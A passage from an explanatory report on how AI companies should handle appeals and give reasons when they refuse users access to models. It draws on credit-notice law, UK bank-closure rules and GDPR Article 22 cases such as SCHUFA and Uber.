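Half of the refused legitimate applicants appeal (396 people), as do 60% of the refused malicious ones (54 people). The reviewers admit 80% of the legitimate appellants and 5% of the malicious ones, so on average about 317 legitimate users and 2.7 malicious users gain access.

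Let H be the harm of one false grant, measured in false refusals. If H is 50, admitting one malicious user does as much harm as wrongly refusing 50 legitimate ones. Leaving aside the cost of review, the appeal does more good than harm as long as 2.7 × H is less than 317, which means that H must be below about 117. This break-even point is the product of three ratios:

(792 ÷ 90) × (50% ÷ 60%) × (80% ÷ 5%) = 8.8 × 0.83 × 16 ≈ 117

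Among people who are refused, there are 8.8 legitimate people for every malicious one. The ratio is lower among those who appeal, because malicious people are slightly more likely to do so. Reviewers are 16 times as likely to admit a legitimate appellant as a malicious one, and a gatekeeper can improve this ratio more easily than the others.

The cost of review makes only a modest difference here. If each of the 450 reviews costs a tenth as much as a false refusal, the break-even point falls from 117 to about 101. Other changes matter far more:

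| Illustrative case, with 10,000 applicants | Legitimate users gained | False grants added | Appeal pays if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 317 | 2.7 | 117 |
| Reviewers admit 20% of malicious appellants | 317 | 10.8 | 29 |
| Reviewers can't tell the groups apart and admit 80% of everyone | 317 | 43.2 | 7 |
| 5% of applicants are malicious, instead of 1% | 304 | 13.5 | 23 |
| Top tier: 5% are malicious, all those refused appeal, and reviewers admit 10% of them | 304 | 45 | 7 |
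| The same top tier with stricter review: reviewers admit 50% of legitimate appellants and 0.5% of malicious ones | 190 | 2.3 | 84 |

A top tier probably attracts more determined attackers, who appeal every time and prepare better cover stories. With ordinary reviewers, allowing appeals would do more good than harm only if a false grant were less than about seven times as bad as a false refusal, which is hard to believe when the tool is for attacking power grids. Stricter review raises that threshold to 84 times, but 114 legitimate users who would have won under the looser standard would lose their appeals.

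Stricter review may still not be enough. If one false grant at the top tier is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, even the strict reviewers in the example do more harm than good. A gatekeeper would also struggle to know the real figures for its own decisions, partly because it learns little about refused users who never appeal.

### Whether appeals make decisions seem fair

People may accept a refusal more readily if they can challenge it, though the evidence for this is mixed. The example leaves out this possible benefit.

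*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing unfavourable social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. No form of appeal made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Participants contested the decision in their written appeals, but some also objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation or to moderation as such, which a reviewer of a single case can do little about.

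As Atreja and colleagues point out, the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing the participants wrote could change the result. The experiment therefore shows how people feel about an appeal they are bound to lose, but it provides little evidence about how they feel when they win, or when they lose after a reviewer has engaged with their argument.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional process in which software decided on loans for a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. People rated the procedure as fairer when it included the right to contest. The study found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes affected these ratings. Even with an appeal on offer, participants could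 still give low ratings to their say in the process and their influence on the result.

These participants read about a right to appeal but did not have to use it. Perhaps people like knowing that they can appeal but think much less of the process once they have lost. Experience on real platforms gives this some support. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examines people's attempts to recover accounts or content through automated appeals, and reports loopholes that left room for discrimination.

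Offering an appeal also does little to make a decision seem legitimate when the reason for it was bad. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about invented cases in which companies made decisions by algorithm. Offering an appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, whereas notices and impact statements generally did not help. Most of the benefit disappeared when the company had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or the person's race. An applicant may well see it as arbitrary if OpenAI turns them away because its software can't read their residence permit.

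None of these experiments involved access to AI models, and security workers who need a model for their job may care more about the result than members of the public judging an imaginary loan. A gatekeeper should therefore design its appeals to get more decisions right and treat any gain in goodwill as a bonus.

### A rule for choosing the depth of review

A refusal should be open to appeal if it rests on a judgement about the applicant, such as who they are, what they have done or what they want the model for. If it rests on a general rule, like OpenAI's exclusion of most individuals from Daybreak Red, the reviewer can check whether the rule covers the applicant. Complaints about the rule itself should go to the people who wrote it. If the company has run out of computing power, admitting one applicant means displacing another, so the reviewer should check only that the company followed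 its own order of priority.

How sure a reviewer must be before granting access depends on how the harm of a false grant compares with that of a false refusal. On the measure used in the example, where a false grant is H times as bad as a false refusal, a reviewer should admit someone only if the chance that they are legitimate is greater than H ÷ (H + 1). That threshold is about 91% if a false grant is 10 times as bad, 99% if it is 100 times as bad, and 99.9% if it is 1,000 times as bad. A reviewer who judged the odds accurately and kept to this threshold would do more good than harm at any tier, before counting the cost of the reviews. A dangerous capability is therefore a reason to make appeals harder to win, but it justifies refusing to hear them only when hardly anyone could produce enough evidence.

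The effort put into reviewing an appeal should depend on how much harm a wrong refusal would do and how much a wrong approval would do. Landau and colleagues likewise advise designers to decide what level of contestability is sufficient in each domain. For a blocked request about ordinary code, where little is at stake either way, a button to report the mistake and a quick second check are enough. Someone banned from the ordinary models can lose their work, while restoring the account usually risks little, so a human reviewer should read the whole file and give the user the benefit of the doubt. A hobbyist who wants attack tools out of curiosity loses little by waiting, so the reviewer need only look for a clear factual mistake.

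Someone like a power-grid tester who is refused the top tier of access should get the most thorough review, because wrongly granting or wrongly refusing access could leave a city without electricity. A specialist should consider new evidence, call the tester's employer and clients, and grant access only when almost no doubt remains.

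## Telling the refused user why

New evidence helps on appeal only if it addresses the reason for the refusal, so the refused user needs to know that reason. A useful statement of reasons includes the fact the gatekeeper relied on, the rule it applied, what would change the result, and how to appeal.

OpenAI's identity check kept rejecting an Estonian resident's permit. The reason may have been that the software could not read this type of permit and applicants had to prove their identity with a document it could read. A different document might have changed the result. Without an explanation, the applicant kept photographing the permit in different light.

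### What US lenders must disclose

US lenders must explain credit refusals in an adverse-action notice, a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) gives three purposes for these notices: exposing discrimination, letting people spot wrong information, and showing them how to get a different answer next time.

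The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include its reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. Under the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Giving AI companies this option would save them from writing reasons for people who don't want them, but it could delay a hospital waiting for a security tool by another month.

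The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, requires lenders to give accurate reasons but little detail. The lender must disclose its principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered. If one was the age of the applicant's car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently.

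However, a lender can't be entirely general. Under the rule, reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just cite "internal standards or policies" or tell applicants that their score was too low. OpenAI's message that an account was "ineligible at this time" would probably not meet that standard.

Many lenders, like many AI companies, use both software and staff to decide applications. If the software refuses an application, the lender must give reasons that come from the factors the software scored. If the application passes the software but a member of staff refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. The lender also can't cite an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough information to decide. An AI company following these rules could not tell an applicant that verification had failed if they had passed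 the identity check and staff had refused them for another reason.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on outside information, such as a report from a credit bureau, which compiles people's borrowing records. The lender must disclose that it did so and, as the FTC (2020) notes, must state that the bureau did not make the decision. The applicant then knows to dispute an incorrect record with the bureau and the decision with the lender. The lender must still give its reasons. If it refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, the CFPB requires it to name the overdue debts as the reason. The OpenAI user who asked whether their failure matched Persona's result similarly wanted to know whose check they had failed.

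### When the lender can't explain its own model

These rules date from a time when lenders added up points on a scorecard. A lender could find the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who had barely passed, and picking the biggest shortfalls. A machine-learning model may combine many factors in ways its owner can't easily trace.

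In a 2022 circular quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not justify breaking the rules because their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, it warned lenders using AI not to rely on its checklist of sample reasons unless the reasons on it specifically and accurately described why they had refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. A lender with an opaque model must still give applicants the actual reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B and not from the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but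 the changes it summarises in *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination and do not change the notice rule. However, the CFPB has withdrawn its plainest statement of the duty and may be less keen to enforce it.

Lenders did not always comply, even while the circulars were in force. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car-loan companies had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons produced accurate ones.

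An accurate reason may still not help the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* describes "reasons without recourse", where a lender names the factors that most influenced its model's decision, but changing them would not get the applicant a loan. An AI company could make the same mistake by telling a researcher that their account is too new when it would still refuse them later for having no employer.

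### Whether notices get mistakes corrected

Credit reports contain plenty of mistakes to correct. In Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors*, more than 4,000 people volunteered to check their reports, and over a quarter found serious errors about debts. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to volunteer. An earlier FTC study avoided this by selecting 1,001 consumers at random, but a study associate reviewed their reports with them and the researchers encouraged them to dispute any errors, which is far more help than a letter provides. Neither study compared people who received a notice with people who didn't, so they don't show how many corrections result from notices.

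People who find a mistake may still be unable to get it corrected. Some participants in Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* lost their disputes despite sending supporting documents. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), by the borrower advocacy group NCLC, describes a Florida case in which a credit bureau and a card lender refused to remove false information from a victim's record even though the thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft. The court did not hold the bureau or the lender responsible. An AI company that gives reasons will get replies, and it needs staff who read them and can act on them.

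From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Customers who see the data, and not just a list of reasons, can find a mistake that the lender did not think important enough to list. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

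### Bank account closures in the UK

Until recently, British banks could close an account without explaining why. This became a political issue in the summer of 2023, when Nigel Farage, the former leader of the Brexit Party, announced that his bank was closing his accounts. The bank was Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest. Farage used a data-protection request to obtain its internal papers, which showed that staff had discussed his political views as well as his value as a customer. NatWest's chief executive resigned that July after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist.

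The government was already reviewing the rules on payment accounts and published proposals for reform the same month. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) found that some customers got two months' notice and others less, and that customers were unlikely to understand why they were losing their accounts.

The result was HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026. A bank closing an account must now give at least 90 days' notice and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an outside body that settles disputes with financial firms.

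These rules cover only accounts opened on or after that date. If the contract allows it, a bank can still close an older account on two months' notice without giving a reason. Larger businesses can agree to give up the new protections.

The bank can skip the 90 days if it considers that the customer has committed an offence by threatening or harassing its staff, or if the customer gave incorrect information and would not have got the account otherwise. It must still send its reasons without delay.

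The new rules require no notice at all in some other cases, including when the bank can't complete its identity checks, when immigration law requires it to close the account, when the Treasury or a regulator orders the closure, and when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime. The first draft required reasonable belief about the crime, but the Treasury lowered the threshold to suspicion after firms objected that belief was too hard to establish.

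AI companies should not copy the exception for identity checks. Customers who fail a check because of a misspelt name or an unfamiliar document are among those who would gain most from an explanation, because they could often fix the problem.

The Treasury expects the reform to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years, but it did not quantify the benefits to customers. It is too early to tell whether the explanations help customers get wrongful closures reversed.

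### The ban on tipping off

A British bank that suspects money laundering must send a suspicious-activity report to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who tell the customer about the report commit an offence if this is likely to harm an investigation, and can go to prison for up to two years. The ban exists because a launderer who learns of the report can move the money or destroy records.

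It also affects innocent people. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a van and deposits an unusual amount of cash, and the bank reports the deposit and decides to close the account. A receipt for the van might settle the matter. The bank may ask ordinary questions about the money, but it may be unable to say that the cash led to the closure without revealing the report. The shopkeeper then doesn't know that the receipt matters.

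The new closure rules leave the ban in place, because any conflicting legal duty overrides the duty to explain. The law firm Bird & Bird likewise noted in *Sit up and give notice* that firms would not have to give their reasons when they suspect financial crime.

Withholding an explanation can itself tip a customer off. If banks explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers could infer from a missing explanation that a report had been made. The other exceptions reduce this risk, because a customer who gets no explanation may only have failed an identity check.

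The ban covers banks and certain other businesses, such as accountants, but not AI companies deciding who may use their models. Unless a court or government order forbids disclosure, an AI company that doesn't explain a refusal has chosen not to.

### How much to tell a refused AI user

A gatekeeper can give full reasons, name only a category such as "identity" or "prohibited use", or give no reason. The right choice depends on why it refused the user.

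| Why the gatekeeper refused | What to tell the user | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mismatch | Full reasons: the document, the detail that did not match and what else the gatekeeper accepts | How the software detects forgeries |
| Policy breach | Full reasons: what the user did, when, and which rule it broke | The score or pattern that drew attention to it |
| Suspected attacker | A category, such as "security concern", and what evidence of identity or work might help | Links to other accounts; tips from outside |
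| Suspected attacker under active investigation | The refusal and how to appeal, with no reason until a set date | Everything else |

People accused of breaking a policy need to know what they are accused of doing, not just the category of violation. The man whose family started No AI Lockout learned only that he had violated Anthropic's usage policy. If a company instead tells a user that their account was used on 3 November to request code for breaking into a hospital's network, the user can produce the hospital's written permission or show that somebody else had got into the account.

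Suspected attackers are the hardest group to decide what to tell, because many of them are not attackers. In the worked example in the previous section, screening refused 792 legitimate applicants and 90 malicious ones. A company that gave no reasons to anyone its software flagged would mostly be withholding them from legitimate people. Before withholding all reasons from a user, the company should have a named member of staff record the evidence against that user and the harm an explanation would do. An independent reviewer may still be able to examine evidence that the user cannot see.

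Whatever the gatekeeper discloses must be true. If it falsely tells a suspected attacker that their document was blurred, and the suspicion is wrong, an honest person will waste days taking better photographs. Citing a "security concern" is vague, but it doesn't mislead the user about what to fix.

### Keeping detection methods secret

Explaining a refusal can help attackers, mainly when the explanation reveals how the company detects them. The company can usually tell users what facts it holds about them without revealing its detection methods. US lenders do something similar when they name a factor in a denial without disclosing how much it counted.

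Some facts are safe to disclose to a refused user because the rule behind them is already public. For example, Anthropic requires some small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year, so telling a firm that it has been registered for only eight months gives an attacker no new information.

Other facts are harder to disclose without revealing the detection method. Suppose a company refuses someone because they use a laptop that once belonged to a banned user. The company can say that it linked their account to a banned one, but mentioning the laptop would show attackers that they need new hardware. An honest person who bought the laptop second-hand won't know to say so, and the reviewer therefore has to consider that possibility without being asked.

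Disclosing facts about the person can also help a forger, who might learn that the date of birth on a fake passport was wrong and correct it. The gatekeeper can make that correction less useful by asking for a different kind of evidence next time, such as a call to the applicant's employer on a number the gatekeeper found itself.

### The same refusal written three ways

A company with thousands of refusals may want to use a language model to write the notices. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested how often model-written explanations gave people a way to turn a denial into an approval. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Putting the actual reasons in the prompt worked best. When the prompt included every reason, three models gave people a way to approval 95% of the time on average. They did worse when it included only the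 smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The company therefore has to record all its reasons when it makes the decision, rather than leave the model to guess them afterwards.

Suppose an invented firm, Marlow Testing, applies for a restricted tier that requires two certified testers. The company refuses because one tester's certificate is in a different surname. It could write:

> Thank you for your interest. We are unable to approve your application at this time. This decision reflects our internal policies.

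Marlow can do nothing with this except apply again or give up. Naming a category is an improvement:

> We have refused your application because we could not confirm your staff's qualifications. You may reapply after seven days.

Marlow now knows which part of the application failed, but it believes that both certificates are valid and will probably send the same ones again. A full statement of reasons would prevent that:

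> We have refused Marlow Testing's application for the security-testing tier. You named two certified testers, Anna Price and Joseph Okoro. We confirmed Mr Okoro's certificate, but the issuer's public register lists the certificate number you gave for Ms Price under the name Anna Hughes. Under rule 4 of our published requirements, you need two testers with current certificates. Your application met all our other requirements. We will approve it if you send proof that Ms Price and Ms Hughes are the same person, or the details of another certified tester. If you think we have made a mistake, you can appeal by replying to this email by 15 January. A member of staff who took no part in this decision will consider your appeal. You keep your current access in the meantime.

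If Ms Price changed her name when she married, a marriage certificate would settle the matter. The third notice takes longer to write than the first, but staff would have to record most of its contents anyway for someone else to review the decision.

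## Human review of refusals made by software

When software refuses someone in the European Union, that person may have a legal right to human review. The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers American companies when they offer services to people in the EU. The Estonian resident whose permit OpenAI's identity check kept rejecting could therefore invoke Article 22 even though OpenAI offers no appeal, but it is less clear whether they would win.

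### When Article 22 applies

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, gives three conditions, and Article 22 applies only if all of them hold:

1. There is a decision about a person. The Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. Software made the decision alone. A company can't get round this by having someone click "confirm". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data-protection authority, quotes EU guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement".
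3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

Such a decision is forbidden, whether or not the person complains, unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Court said that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

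The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. Even when one of the exceptions applies, software can base a decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 is narrower than a right of appeal because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a member of staff properly considers an application and refuses it, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest the decision. An applicant whom an employee misjudged after reading the whole file can therefore have fewer rights than one refused by software in seconds. A gatekeeper that offered appeals only where Article 22 requires them would offer none to applicants refused by its own staff.

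### SCHUFA and the outside score

The 2023 judgment concerned a woman whom the Court called OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

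If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court instead held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. SCHUFA therefore had to fit one of the exceptions and explain its scoring.

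If OpenAI refuses nearly everyone who fails Persona's identity check, the check looks a lot like SCHUFA's score. But SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas an identity firm may only be following its client's instructions. In that case, the client owes the explanation. Either way, if the refusal is serious enough for Article 22 to apply, one of the two companies has to answer the OpenAI user who asked whether Persona's result had caused the failure.

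### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the firm to explain its reasoning. The firm claimed trade secrecy but lost in court in October 2019.

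Dun & Bradstreet then gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK went back to court, where the judges saw clear signs that the firm's explanation was false, because the information it had sent her showed a very good credit standing.

A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to compare with hers. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain, briefly and in language she could understand, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The full notice to Marlow Testing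 in the previous section does this by stating what would get Marlow approved.

The Court based this right on the right to contest a decision, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision made by software if they don't understand the reasons for it. An AI company that accepts appeals but gives only "a violation of our usage policy" as the reason would have trouble meeting that standard where Article 22 applies.

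A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court held that EU law did not allow this. The Court didn't discuss methods that companies keep secret to stop attackers, but many of those are probably trade secrets too.

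### Uber, Ola and the drivers

The closest precedents for an AI company's account ban come from ride-hailing. Uber told four drivers that it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud. Its software had flagged them, and two employees from its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

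The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because it looked at what the employees had contributed. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber could not show how staff had influenced the decision in three of the four cases. There was no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their side, and its messages to them hadn't stated what they had done wrong. The court held that software alone had made these three decisions. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview with them before closing the account.

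Uber had also refused to explain its fraud detection, arguing that drivers could use the information to get round it. AI companies make the same argument about their own checks. The court rejected Uber's argument because the company had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

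The same appeal court ruled that day in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, which concerned access to information rather than dismissal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that drivers wanted to know about, among other things, the "fraud probability score" Ola used. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* says that the judgments recognised drivers' right to learn the logic behind software used for matching, fraud detection and pricing. A driver can therefore ask about the score before losing their account because of it.

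In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts with no human involved. The decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority, which had worked on the case. An AI company therefore can't assume that a suspension falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR just because it is temporary.

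Uber disputes some of the facts and has appealed. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

### How well the rights work in practice

The complaint that led to that fine was made in 2020, and the conduct at issue had ended by 2022. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, but the case then had to go back to the German court. CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to get her explanation in 2025. If a security tester had to wait that long for access to a model, hardly anyone would still be using it by then.

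These cases raised new legal questions, so they probably took longer than most. The authorities are also busy. The French authority alone received 20,150 complaints of all kinds in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* (2026) counts 1,299 procedures across Europe under the system for cross-border cases, of which 572 led to final decisions. A complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic will often fall under this system.

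Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, rose from 555 to 2,725 in a year, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor EDPS reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The EDPS linked the rise to AI tools. Most of the complaints were outside its remit, and only 133 were admissible.

Few complaints end in a fine. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Netherlands imposed one in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. An authority can also order a company to change a practice, so the other complaints may still have achieved something. By May 2026, close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were under challenge. Even a fine that the company pays doesn't reopen anyone's account.

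Many people never complain. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. An AI company could tell its own users about this right with one sentence in the refusal notice.

A user who has been refused access can probably make the best use of Article 22 by citing it in a letter to the company. The GDPR gives companies one month to answer a request, or three if it is complex, and a company that knows about the Uber fine has a reason to have a person review the case. If the company refuses, the user faces the delays described above.

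### Whether human reviewers correct software

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer agrees with the software every time. The tendency to trust software too much is called automation bias. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, both beginners and experienced radiologists became significantly less accurate, so a gatekeeper can't solve the problem just by hiring senior reviewers.

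Durham police in England had a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. In Poland, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, staff at public employment offices received a handbook stating that the system would record any change they made to its results. They feared punishment for mistakes, so they rarely went against the software. The Polish staff may have known that the software was wrong, in which case training them to be more sceptical would not have helped much.

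People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust software that is more accurate than they are. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that this tends to happen in decisions about people, such as visas and loans. A reviewer who distrusts the software might be won over by an attacker's letter and grant access that the software had correctly refused.

Most of this evidence concerns people who saw the software's suggestion before making a first decision. In an appeal, the refused user has already told the reviewer that the software is wrong and may have sent evidence, which should make it easier for the reviewer to disagree with the software. But the reviewer also opens a file already marked "banned", and the Dutch guide warns that labels such as "potential fraudster" affect how the reader interprets everything that follows.

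Anthropic overturned about 3% of the appeals it received in the second half of 2025. That could mean that its bans were nearly always right or that its reviewers nearly always deferred to the original decision, and the figures don't show which.

A gatekeeper can check whether reviewers are really assessing cases by mixing test cases into the queue. The Dutch guide suggests adding people whom the software did not select, so that reviewers can't assume that everyone they see is a suspect. In an appeal queue, these could be accounts in good standing, presented as banned by the software. A reviewer who upholds those bans is not really assessing the cases. The gatekeeper can also hide the danger score until the reviewer has read the user's explanation and written down a first view.

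### The law in the UK and the EU is changing

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company in the UK can now generally let software make significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, if the decisions don't use sensitive data. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which leaves the arguments from the Uber case open.

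Since 19 June 2026, the Act has also required companies to provide a way to complain about how they handle personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A refused user in Britain may find this quicker than going to the regulator, but while the company must respond, it does not have to change its decision.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to PPC Land, the text would let a company leave a decision entirely to software even if a human could have made the same decision. A refused user could no longer argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because a member of staff could have checked the document.

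The proposed redesign of Article 22 may not happen. A draft compromise circulated among the member states in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the redesign appeared to have been dropped. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's separate AI proposal on 7 May, and by June the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22's future was still unsettled when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August.

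The EU has also adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border complaints, which applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 under a simplified procedure, and can take up to 12 more in complex cases. These limits would have helped the Uber drivers a great deal, but they are still too long for someone who needs a model this month.

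### Applying the tests to an automated ban

Suppose a self-employed security tester in Madrid pays for Claude and uses it every working day. Monitoring software misclassifies an authorised test as an attack and closes the account. This is clearly a decision about a person. It is solely automated if no one reviewed the case before the account closed, but only Anthropic would know whether anyone did. A later appeal doesn't change how the first decision was made, although it may provide the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

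The tester has a good argument that the ban is serious enough. The Amsterdam court found that Uber's deactivations had a legal effect because they ended the drivers' contracts, and that they also cost the drivers their work. The tester's ban could have had both effects. The argument is weaker for someone who used a free account to plan holidays, and a student who relied on the account for a thesis falls in between. A single blocked request would almost never qualify. CK's case doesn't set a minimum, because the Court did not discuss whether losing a €10 phone contract was serious enough.

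The exceptions are harder to predict. Anthropic bans so many accounts that it could argue it can't perform its contracts safely if an employee must read every file before a ban. The tester could reply that software might pause the account while an employee decides whether to close it. The GDPR mentions automated decisions that keep a service secure, but only where a law authorises them, and a company's own safety policy is not a law. Consent included in the terms of service is unlikely to be explicit.

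The most defensible arrangement is probably for software to suspend an account immediately if the danger is urgent, and for a human to review the case promptly when the user asks. A court could still decide that a human should have reviewed the case before the suspension, as the Dutch authority did with Uber.

### Applying them to a failed identity check

Refusing the Estonian resident's application to Daybreak is also a decision about a person. OpenAI's support staff can't override the result, which suggests that software alone made the decision, although other OpenAI staff might look at some cases.

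The most doubtful point is whether the refusal is serious enough. A refused applicant can still use ordinary ChatGPT and misses out only on having fewer security requests refused. They could compare this to being refused a loan, and the comparison is stronger if their job depends on the access and no other company offers a similar model. OpenAI could answer that most people manage without it. No court has had to decide whether being refused a restricted tier of an AI model is serious enough.

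If the refusal is serious enough, OpenAI would need an exception to let software make it alone. OpenAI may well need to check identity before it gives someone a stronger tool, but it is less obvious that software must do this alone, since bank staff have compared faces with documents for decades. A check that matches a live selfie with a photo also uses biometric data, which would normally require explicit consent. Consent is more convincing when people have a real choice, so offering a manual check would help the applicant and strengthen OpenAI's position.

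Anyone can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have errors corrected, even if the decision was trivial or a human made it. Nigel Farage used a similar right under British law to get Coutts's internal papers. The Estonian resident's copy might show that the software had misread the permit's number or treated the permit as an unsupported document.

### Organisations have no such right

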